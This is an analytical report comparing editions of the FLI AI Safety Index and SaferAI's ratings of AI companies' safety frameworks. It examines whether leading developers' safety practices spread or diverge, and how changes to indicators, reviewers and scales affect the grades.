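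Some of the leading companies' practices in this domain have not spread. In July 2026, Anthropic was the only company that shared both its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) and a document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI shared only the behaviour document, and xAI had released some system prompts. The other six companies shared neither.

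Safety frameworks is the only domain in which all six companies in the fixed group improved. The leaders gained 1.4 points and the others 1.1. Meta and xAI went from an F to a D+ once they had at least a draft framework for reviewers to read. Z.ai still had no framework in July 2026, but it received a D- because it has a safety team and has signed voluntary commitments. Reviewers reward detail as well as firmness in this domain. Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- in July 2026, while reviewers were criticising it for weakening its pause commitment. Its previous score was 2.65 and a B- starts at 2.7, so the increase may have been very small.

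All three leaders received a C+ for risk assessment in July 2026. Their grades converged partly because Anthropic and OpenAI fell from the B each had received in December 2025. In July 2025, reviewers had praised Anthropic as the only company to run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, in this case related to biological weapons. No competitor in the index adopted the practice for its flagship model. Anthropic did not include such a trial in its next round of testing, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one for the models it graded.

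Privacy practices changed in a similar way. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only graded company that did not train its models on users' conversations by default. It changed that policy the following month, and in December a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute observed that every company now trained on such data. In both cases the companies became more alike because the leader gave up a stricter practice. Convergence was upward in at least one other case, when Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its whistleblowing policy.

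Scores for current harms were erratic. OpenAI's went from a D+ to a B, then to a C- and a C. The domain relies heavily on benchmarks, some of which the institute has replaced between editions. Poor grades also reflect events outside the laboratory. In July 2026, reviewers considered lawsuits that blamed chatbots for suicides and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. Z.ai received a C- in the same edition, well above Meta and xAI, so the usual ranking does not hold in every domain.

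The leaders also improved in governance, but less steadily. Anthropic received an A- in July 2025, partly because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires a company to balance profit with a public purpose. Its grade has been lower since. OpenAI's grade rose in December 2025 after it restructured into the same kind of corporation, an outcome one reviewer called "far better than expected". xAI and Z.ai both had an F by July 2026.

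### Existential safety

No company has scored above a D+ for existential safety in any edition. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and the three newcomers have received an F every time. In July 2025 a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called the domain "deeply disturbing". The reviewer pointed out that the companies expected to build AI as capable as humans within a decade, yet none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for what to do if they succeeded.

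OpenAI got an F that summer because reviewers thought it had lost most of its safety researchers and gave safety less attention. A year later it was back up to a D+. In July 2026, reviewers thought the three leaders were ahead mainly because they do more safety research and support outside researchers, but found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of them. One panellist objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Another described Anthropic's plan as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

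Low grades here also limit how far companies could rise by copying one another. A company that matched the best grade in every domain in July 2026 would still have scored below a B overall. If the whole industry caught up with its leaders, it would reach a level the panel considers mediocre, with almost no progress on the risks the institute cares about most.

### How much six companies and four dates can establish

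The gap grew in these grades, which cover most of the largest Western developers, but it is far less certain that this reflects a lasting tendency. With only six companies, the catch-up slope of +0.23 has a standard error of 0.40, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 (rapid catch-up) to +1.3 (rapid divergence).

The slope depends heavily on which companies are included. It falls to +0.05 without xAI and rises to +0.52 without Meta. It stays positive whichever company is left out, but +0.05 is too close to zero to show much of a pattern.

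The result can also be tested by calculating how often chance would produce it. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six companies, and in three of them the chosen companies' total gain is at least as large as the leaders' actual gain. If gains were unrelated to starting position, a result this favourable to the leaders would therefore occur about 15% of the time, which most researchers would not regard as strong evidence.

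Regression to the mean is less of a worry because it creates a false appearance of catch-up, and these scores show no catch-up. It could still have hidden some divergence. Comparing companies' December 2024 scores with their gains from July 2025 to July 2026 removes most of this effect and gives a slope of +0.13. Without xAI, the slope is −0.16, so this test is also inconclusive.

The lower-ranked companies' scores also probably vary more than their conduct does. DeepSeek's score for risk assessment rose from 0 in July 2025 to 1.00 in December, then fell back to an F in July 2026. Yet in December the Future of Life Institute was still urging DeepSeek to publish basic evaluations of its models. When reviewers have little evidence about a company, a new panellist or extra background on Chinese regulation can easily move its score by half a point.

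The results also depend on the starting date. More than half of the growth in the gap came between the first two editions. From July 2025 to July 2026, the average of the fixed group rose by only 0.07 points and the catch-up slope was almost zero. The spread grew from 0.68 to 0.74 over that year, but it would have shrunk to 0.64 if xAI's score had not fallen after December 2025.

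## The FLI AI Safety Index: how much of the change comes from the index itself

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its index most between December 2024 and July 2025. The gap between the leaders and the other companies also grew mostly in that period. Without the domain that FLI redefined most, the gap barely grew over those seven months, although it widened later.

### Changes to the indicators

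The total number of indicators fell from 42 to 33, then rose to 35 and 37.

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Current harms | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Information sharing | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

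Every domain has equal weight, so removing indicators from a domain gives each remaining one more influence. The governance domain originally included boards of directors, partnerships and mission statements. Since December 2025, three of its four indicators have concerned whistleblowing, so a better whistleblowing policy can now raise a company's grade more than it could in 2024.

A domain's indicators may have changed even if their number has not. Risk assessment has always had six, but FLI replaced two of them after the first edition. It dropped the indicators on outside researchers' access to released models and on forecasts made before training, and added indicators on independent review and on how hard testers try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

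FLI's choice of indicators may also hide convergence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the first selection criterion is that an indicator should reveal substantive differences between companies. A practice that every company has adopted doesn't meet this criterion. For example, the first edition compared terms of service and found nearly identical disclaimers at all six companies, and the next edition had no such indicator. If FLI drops indicators once companies agree on them, the remaining ones will make companies look further apart than they are.

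### The redefined domain

In December 2024 the information-sharing domain was called "Transparency and Communication", and three of its five indicators concerned politics and public messaging: lobbying on safety laws, testimony to policymakers, and leaders' statements about catastrophic risks. The other two were a company's score on Stanford's transparency index and how much it published about its safety tests. The grading scale also required a company to advocate actively for safety regulation to earn an A.

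By July 2025 the domain was called "Information Sharing". FLI had moved lobbying to the governance domain and dropped the Stanford score. New indicators covered whether a company published its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave, whether it reported serious incidents, and whether it took part in a voluntary G7 reporting scheme. Answering FLI's survey also became a regular indicator. Of the original five indicators, only the one on leaders' statements about extreme risks stayed in the domain largely unchanged.

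Dividing the change in each company's domain score by six shows how much this domain contributed to its overall score.

| Company | Domain score, December 2024 | Domain score, July 2025 | Effect on overall score | Total change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.63 | 3.70 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| OpenAI | 0.88 | 3.00 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.13 | 3.00 | +0.31 | +0.21 |
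| Meta | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.17 | +0.41 |
| xAI | 2.23 | 2.30 | +0.01 | +0.48 |
| Z.ai | 2.17 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.49 |

The domain supplied about two-thirds of Anthropic's rise and almost half of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind would have fallen without it, since its average in the other five domains dropped from 1.64 to 1.51. (Anyone working from the letter grades, such as Anthropic's jump from D+ to A-, would get slightly larger effects for the three leaders: 0.40, 0.38 and 0.33.)

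Much of the conduct that earned the higher grades predated the first edition. Anthropic published the principles it trains its models on in May 2023 and has regularly published system prompts since August 2024. OpenAI released the first version of its behaviour specification in May 2024. FLI collected evidence for the first edition until late November 2024, so this material was already public when Anthropic received a D+ and OpenAI a D-.

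A penalty may have exaggerated the change. In the first edition's grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute said it would deduct "one grade point" (elsewhere in the edition, "one grade step") in this domain from companies that refused to return its survey. It did not name the companies it penalised. Only xAI and Z.ai had answered the questions, and they had the two highest scores in the domain. Anthropic skipped the survey again in July 2025 but scored 3.7 out of a maximum of 4.3, so it cannot have lost a full point that time. If Anthropic did lose a point in 2024, the end of the penalty explains 0.17 points of its overall rise.

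Some of the improvement was real. OpenAI had declined to cooperate with the first survey but answered the second, and it updated its behaviour specification twice in early 2025. Leaving the domain out therefore removes some genuine progress along with the instrument change. With that caution, the results for the six companies in every edition are:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
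|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all domains | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Average without information sharing | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.62 | about 1.5 |
| Gap between leaders and others, all domains | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Gap without information sharing | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.20 | about 1.3 |

The last column is approximate because the July 2026 edition gives domain results as letter grades. Most of the rise in the average remains, but about half of the growth in the gap does not. The old criteria favoured xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, warned about AI risks and supported a Californian safety bill, while the new criteria favoured companies that publish detailed documents, mostly the leaders.

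### Indicators that moved, left or came back

In December 2025, the index moved lobbying back to information sharing after one edition in governance. Such a move can change a company's domain scores. Reviewers had marked Google DeepMind down for lobbying against safety laws, and when lobbying left governance, the company's governance score rose from 1.00 to 1.80 while its information-sharing score fell from 3.00 to 2.28. The two changes nearly cancel in the overall score, but anyone following a single domain would see a large improvement or decline.

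Lobbying was only one cause. Google DeepMind also answered the survey for the first time, and its description of its whistleblowing policy helped its governance grade. Answering the survey can raise a company's score in two ways, because one indicator rewards companies for answering and the answers provide evidence for other indicators. In July 2026 Meta answered for the first time since the index began using its shorter questionnaire, and its score rose. xAI skipped the survey for the first time, and its score fell. Both companies' conduct also changed, so it is unclear from their scores how much of the change came from the survey.

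The benchmarks in the current-harms domain have changed between editions. The first edition used two public rankings of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. In July 2025 FLI used a contest run with the UK's AI Security Institute and a security test by the technology company Cisco. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), FLI removed both because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It then adopted tests from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that cover deception, overconfidence and help with bioweapons as well as resistance to attacks.

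OpenAI's score in this domain rose from 1.68 to 3.00 and then fell to 1.77 over these three editions, which added 0.22 points to its overall score and then removed 0.21. Its models probably became harder to attack in early 2025, as reviewers noted, but the later fall coincided with new tests and reports of psychological harm to users. The benchmark scores can't be treated as one continuous series.

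FLI added two indicators in July 2026, one on safety incidents and one on military use. The first was new, but military use had appeared under governance in the first edition and was then absent for two editions. A company that signed defence contracts in 2025 could therefore have faced no penalty under a dedicated indicator until 2026, when the same contracts would count as a current harm.

### Letter grades and newcomers

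The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) marks changes in overall letter grades with arrows. OpenAI has a downward arrow because its score fell by 0.03 points, enough to drop it below a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither has an arrow because their letter grades did not change. A reader who looks only at the arrows would miss these two larger declines.

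New companies distort the average in a similar way. The average of all rated companies fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, while the fixed group's average fell only from 1.74 to 1.63. Mistral, the only new company, scored 0.33. Without it, the average would have been 1.39, so its arrival accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.28-point fall. DeepSeek, which is outside the fixed group, lost more than half a point, and that accounts for another 0.07.

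### How many people set a grade

The panel had seven members in the first edition, then six, eight and seven in the next three. Only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on all four panels. A stricter or more lenient replacement could move every company's score even if no company changed its conduct.

Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error, but the published averages give some indication of how many people graded each domain. In July 2025, the scores in four of the six domains are all multiples of 0.05, as they would be if FLI had averaged two grades. The existential safety scores are consistent with an average of three grades. In information sharing, all seven scores are exact letter values, such as 3.7 for an A- and 2.3 for a C+. Averages of differing grades would rarely produce that result for all seven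 companies, so either one person graded the domain or the reviewers agreed about every company. FLI refers to "reviewers" there, which suggests they agreed. The number of reviewers matters because this domain had the largest gains.

The first edition had at least four graders in every section, and since December 2025 FLI's stated rule has been to publish a domain score only if at least three people graded it. July 2025 may therefore be the noisiest edition. Anthropic's 2.15 for its safety framework in that edition could be the average of a C+ and a C, which would suggest near agreement, or of a B and a D+, which would suggest a serious dispute.

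A rough calculation shows the possible size of the error. Suppose each reviewer's grade typically differs from the consensus by half a point, and the errors are independent. With $k$ reviewers in each of six domains, the typical error in the change between two editions is

$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{6k}}$$

This gives 0.14 points for four reviewers per domain and 0.20 for two. OpenAI's fall of 0.03 is too small to interpret, but its first gain of 0.78 is well outside this range. In practice, errors are correlated across domains, because a strict reviewer may mark every domain harshly. This correlation makes scores more sensitive to a change of reviewers, but it matters less when the same reviewers return.

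The scores of companies without a safety framework are a partial check on the grading, because the most important fact about these companies in that domain stays the same. Meta, xAI and Z.ai each scored 0.35 without a published framework in December 2024. Z.ai and DeepSeek scored 0 in July 2025. In December 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.55, and Z.ai scored 0.88 because reviewers credited its safety team and a promise about disclosures to regulators. DeepSeek still had no framework, but its rise from 0 to 0.55 added 0.09 to its overall score.

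### Chinese companies

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute called its own method "rather Western-centric". The index rewards voluntary commitments and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulates generative AI, so companies there have less reason to write their own rules. The index may also have missed some evidence because of language barriers.

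FLI responded in the next edition by giving reviewers summaries of Chinese laws, technical standards and draft rules for the domains they affected. It also recruited Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers then gave Chinese companies credit for binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. DeepSeek's score for information sharing went from 0 to 1.74, which accounted for 0.29 points of the company's 0.65-point overall increase.

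Part of this was probably a correction of earlier grades that had been too low. DeepSeek had also taken new steps, such as contributing to national standards, and its employees had begun speaking more openly about extreme risks. The timing makes it impossible to say how much each factor contributed. But the summaries can't explain DeepSeek's 0.55-point drop in July 2026, because FLI kept them in that month's edition. FLI also criticised Chinese companies there for relying on the government to set their safety strategy, which it described as "complete passivity".

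Reviewers can treat the index as a measure of the precautions surrounding a model, in which case legally required precautions should count as much as voluntary ones, or as a measure of a company's own initiative, in which case compliance should earn little credit. A change in their emphasis could therefore move Chinese companies' scores even when the law and the companies stay the same.

The same problem now affects Western companies. FLI began giving reviewers the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice for AI in December 2025, and in July 2026 it added laws from California, New York and Illinois. FLI told reviewers to treat these documents as context, not as a marking scheme. Even so, a practice that looked generous in 2024 may look like the legal minimum in 2026, and reviewers may mark it lower.

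### The institute's independence

FLI campaigns on the issues it grades. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Two months later, the index began to record whether each company had endorsed the statement. Companies also earn credit for answering FLI's survey. A sceptic could reasonably object that the index rewards companies for agreeing and cooperating with FLI.

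The lobbying indicator is open to a broader version of this objection. In the first edition, reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing SB 1047, the Californian bill that Musk supported. Someone who thought the bill was badly designed would see this criticism as a judgement about politics, not safety. FLI also chooses the panel, and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, invited the first one. Some members are advocates, including Revanur, who runs a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

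FLI defends the index mainly by describing its safeguards. Outside experts assign all the grades, and FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. FLI publishes the evidence with links to its sources, so companies and critics can check it. It also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgements. These safeguards protect against FLI staff changing a grade, but staff still choose the indicators and compile the evidence.

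The scores allow some tests of the charge. The statement and the survey are two of ten indicators in one domain. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on both would add only 0.13 points to a company's overall score ($4 \times 0.2 / 6$). Anthropic ranked first in the first two editions without completing the survey. Z.ai has answered every survey, and its leadership endorsed the superintelligence statement, yet it received a D- in July 2026.

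The existential-safety domain reflects FLI's concerns more than any other domain does, and FLI notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover the subject. Removing it from the December 2025 scores raises all eight companies' averages but does not change their order. The gap between the leaders and the other three companies in the fixed group grows slightly, from 1.22 to 1.31. FLI's priorities therefore lower scores across the industry but do not create the leaders' advantage.

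A constant bias would also matter less for trends than for levels. If the panel always marks Meta half a point too low, Meta's gain between editions is still correct. New criteria are a bigger problem because they can change the bias. The superintelligence statement is one example, though its effect is probably small.

### The safest comparisons between editions

The December 2025 and July 2026 editions are the best pair to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators, adding only two in current harms, and six of the seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. Even so, the fixed group's fall of 0.11 points is small enough that slightly stricter marking could explain it. xAI's loss of 0.52 points is harder to explain that way, even allowing for its missing survey.

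The most consistent evidence over a full year comes from risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, which have kept the same 14 indicators since July 2025. The averages below are calculated by converting the published letter grades to numbers in all three editions, so the rounding is at least consistent.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaders | 1.44 | 2.02 | 1.94 |
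| Other three companies | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Gap | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

Both groups improved in the second half of 2025 and slipped slightly afterwards, but the leaders gained more over the year. This is evidence that the gap really widened, though moderately. The July 2025 starting point is the weakest part of the comparison because so few people seem to have graded each domain. Comparisons that start in December 2024 are even less reliable, especially in information sharing, where a company could move from a D+ to an A- largely by continuing to publish what it already published.

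## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI grades a narrower range of evidence than the Future of Life Institute. Since July 2025 it has scored only the text of companies' safety frameworks, using the same criteria. Scores for five frontier developers barely changed between the July 2025 edition and a later, more detailed assessment of twelve companies. The later assessment also shows that good provisions already exist for many parts of risk management, but few companies have adopted them.

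### From a checklist to a score

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Chow, in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported in TIME that its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. Campos and other researchers drew that standard from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have managed serious risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues then divided it into 65 criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

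- risk identification: listing known dangers, searching for unknown ones and working out how each could cause harm
- risk analysis and evaluation: stating how much risk the company accepts, and setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and for the safeguards they require
- risk treatment: security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that these continue to work
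- risk governance: who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the process and what the company tells outsiders

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The researchers publish a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, so readers can challenge any judgement.

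One criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. To satisfy the checklist, the framework must state a tolerance for each type of danger. This can be a quantity, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or just a scenario described in words.

| Company | Score | What the framework contains |
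|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | Outcomes to prevent for each type of danger, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| OpenAI | 50% | A definition of severe harm: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 50% | A figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but none for loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | A reference to "severe harm" without a definition |

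Anthropic scored 25%. No company scores above 10% on a further criterion, which requires the company to attach probabilities to its scenarios. All twelve score zero on another, which requires a fully numerical tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

Meta therefore scores 75%, 10% and 0% on three equally weighted criteria, an average of 28%. This average counts for 80% of the mark for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for example by consulting regulators, and Meta scores zero on that. Its total mark for setting a risk tolerance is 22%, the highest of any company.

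The topic makes up 35% of its dimension, and the dimension 25% of the total. The original criterion's share of the total is therefore

$$0.33 \times 0.80 \times 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.023$$

Meta's score of 75% on one criterion adds 1.7 points to its overall score, while Google DeepMind's 10% adds 0.2. If Google DeepMind copied Meta's provision, it would gain only 1.5 points. A company has to improve on many criteria before its overall score changes much.

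### Anthropic's apparent decline

In October 2024 SaferAI graded companies' risk management out of five. Anthropic received 2.2, the highest score, and xAI received 0. SaferAI's post *Towards quantitative AI risk management* says a company needed more than 4 to count as strong.

SaferAI released its next ratings on 17 July 2025, this time as percentages. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies that advertise their interest in safety, such as Anthropic, fell far short of strong risk management.

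A score of 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, so Anthropic, the top scorer in the first edition, appears to have lost nine percentage points. xAI, which scored lowest, appears to have gained 18. On a chart of both editions, the gap between the two companies would appear to shrink from 44 points to 17.

SaferAI changed which documents it assessed, so Anthropic's apparent fall is not evidence of decline. The first edition covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models, while later editions cover only the framework. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. Large companies also publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage, and reports on models vary too much in detail to compare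 consistently.

The change was likely to lower the scores of companies that publish a lot of safety research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both do, and both scored lower in July 2025 than in the first edition. For example, Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody listed in advance. SaferAI now ignores that research because Anthropic may have discontinued the practice, and Anthropic scores zero on the criteria for identifying unknown risks. Those criteria carry 5% of the total weight, so this exclusion alone could lower a company's score by up to five points.

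xAI's gain has a firmer basis. It released a draft framework in February 2025, between the two editions, and so gave SaferAI a document to grade. Even so, its 0 and its 18% come from different scales and different bodies of evidence, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Little movement since July 2025

The later assessment by Stelling and colleagues covers twelve companies, including all five above. It uses the same 65 criteria as the July 2025 edition, which makes it a much better comparison.

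| Company | July 2025 | Twelve-company assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |
| Average | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Spread | 7.0 | 7.3 |

Neither the average nor the spread changed meaningfully, and small marking errors could easily explain the differences. If the researchers typically misjudged each of the 65 criteria by 15 points, with independent errors and equal weights, the typical error in the total would be $15/\sqrt{65}$, or about 1.9 points. The actual weights are unequal, which makes the error somewhat larger. Stelling and colleagues also print slightly different totals in their main text and appendix, such as 34% and 35% for Anthropic. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is therefore too small to interpret.

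Companies seldom rewrite their safety frameworks, which also helps explain the lack of movement in the ratings. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while the researchers were working. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and was still in force in July 2026. If OpenAI had greatly improved its safety practices in the meantime, these ratings would not have reflected it.

Anthropic has since changed its framework more than any of the other rated companies. The researchers scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released the third version on 24 February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The 34% score therefore applies to the framework as it stood before Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

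The Future of Life Institute says that SaferAI had updated its ratings again by July 2026, but does not say whether the update covers the third version. The institute did consider version 3.2 in its own July index. For that index, it used SaferAI's criteria for frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel assigned the grades.

Even a new score might reveal little about the pause commitment. The criterion for stopping development when safeguards are inadequate counts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it for version 2.2. Losing all of that credit would lower its total by only 1.6 points, which better reporting elsewhere in the policy could easily offset.

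### The peer ceiling

To calculate the peer ceiling, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and add these scores up using the usual weights. If $x_{ij}$ is the score of company $i$ on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, a company's total $S_i$ and the peer ceiling $P$ are

$$S_i = \sum_j w_j x_{ij} \qquad\qquad P = \sum_j w_j \max_i x_{ij}$$

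Here is a small example with actual scores for three companies on three criteria. It gives the criteria equal weight for simplicity.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta | Cohere | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the known types of risk | 75% | 25% | 10% | 75% |
| Explains how it models threats | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Puts severe and probable risks first | 10% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Average | 32% | 33% | 28% | 67% |

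The three companies have similar averages, but each is best at something different. Any of them could roughly double its score by adopting the best provisions of the other two.

Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 51% and the median company scores 18%.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
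| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
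| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

(Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind here, unlike in the AI Safety Index, because SaferAI counts only explicit commitments in the framework.)

The 33-point gap between the median and the ceiling suggests that many good provisions have not spread. If the median company adopted Anthropic's whole framework, its score would rise to 34%, closing only about half the gap. Anthropic could gain 17 points by adopting other companies' provisions.

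Marking errors inflate the ceiling, because the highest of twelve scores is more likely than the others to be too generous. A rough calculation suggests that this effect cannot explain the whole 32-point gap between the ceiling and the average total of 19%. If the twelve companies were equally good and the errors normally distributed, the highest score on a criterion would exceed the average by about 1.6 times the typical error. Errors alone would therefore produce a 32-point gap only if the typical error were about 20 points on every criterion. The ceiling also tends to rise when SaferAI rates more companies, so comparisons between editions should use the same group of companies.

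The median leaves out companies that had not published a framework. Six companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not done so by the time of the assessment. Counting each of them as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%.

### Which provisions have spread

Governance has the highest ceiling, 75%, and the largest gap, 55 points. It should be the easiest dimension to copy because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, risk committees and auditors. One provision has become common, with nine of the twelve companies scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

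Most of the other practices remain rare. Only Anthropic has a clearly dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion is zero. OpenAI scores 90% for the Safety Advisory Group that advises its leaders, but Anthropic scores 10% because it has no standing committee of this kind. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, are the only companies that score above 25% for a board committee on risk. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-scoring companies, have therefore not adopted each other's best ideas, at least in their written frameworks.

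Risk analysis and evaluation has a ceiling of only 28%, so companies have few good examples to imitate. No company commits to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of harmful requests. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better governance mainly requires companies to adopt established practices, whereas the methods for this kind of analysis may not exist yet. If they don't, imitation alone would not help much.

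On some criteria, the companies are alike because they all score very low. All twelve score zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none scores above 10% for looking for previously unknown types of risk.

### Good provisions from outside the frontier

Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five frontier companies. Companies outside this group score highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. Amazon scores 74% for its security measures, which it describes over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. NVIDIA leads on risk culture and promises regular safety drills. Microsoft scores highest for internal audit, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scores highest for annual external audits.

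On more than a third of the criteria, the frontier companies would have to learn from companies with less capable models. Three of the five frontier companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, also score below the median for governance. These results complicate the idea that one careful frontier company sets the standard and others follow.

But these other companies may find strong promises easier to make, because a company whose models are far from any danger threshold can commit to strict measures without expecting to apply them soon. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest comparing the strength of commitments with documented practice. If they are right, some of the 24 leading provisions have never been seriously tested, and a frontier developer might have good reason to hesitate before copying them.

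G42's scores need extra caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. The researchers disclose this, but SaferAI's advice could easily have made the framework fit SaferAI's criteria. G42 ranks third overall and has the highest score on several criteria. Removing it would leave the median at 18% but lower some of the highest scores. The highest score for having a management committee for risk, for example, would fall from 90% to 25%.

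### The revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI revised its framework in August 2025, and Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its own the following month. Both weakened some of their commitments without explaining why.

xAI had promised in its February draft to let outside experts test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency with a statement that it may do so. Its scores fell for outside checks, escalation procedures and information sharing. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities.

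Google DeepMind made several of its provisions less precise:

- It had defined one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version refers only to "historical rates".
- It had listed the evidence it would use to monitor models after release, such as attempted misuse and further test results. It replaced the list with a general reference to monitoring.
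- It had named three internal councils with a role in governance. It now refers to an "appropriate governance function".

These changes lowered Google DeepMind's scores for defining thresholds, monitoring safeguards and having an advisory body. The company also lost points for risk tolerance because it added a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that SaferAI scored had similar provisions, so this practice did become more common among leading developers, but it makes standards easier to relax. The similarity does not prove that Google DeepMind copied its rivals.

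The effect on the totals was small. xAI's score fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16%, while Google DeepMind's stayed at 20%. One reason is that there are many criteria, so each has little effect on the total. Google DeepMind scores 25% for describing its thresholds in words, a criterion with a weight of 2.2%. If it previously scored 50%, the change would have lowered its total by about half a point. Improvements elsewhere in the new version may have offset such losses.

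A reader who followed only the totals would therefore have missed both retreats. The individual scores are more informative, but they don't show why a company changed its text. It may have learned that an earlier threshold made no sense, or wanted more freedom to release a model. Companies can help outsiders judge such changes by explaining their reasons, as Anthropic did at length when it replaced its framework in 2026.

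### Promises on paper

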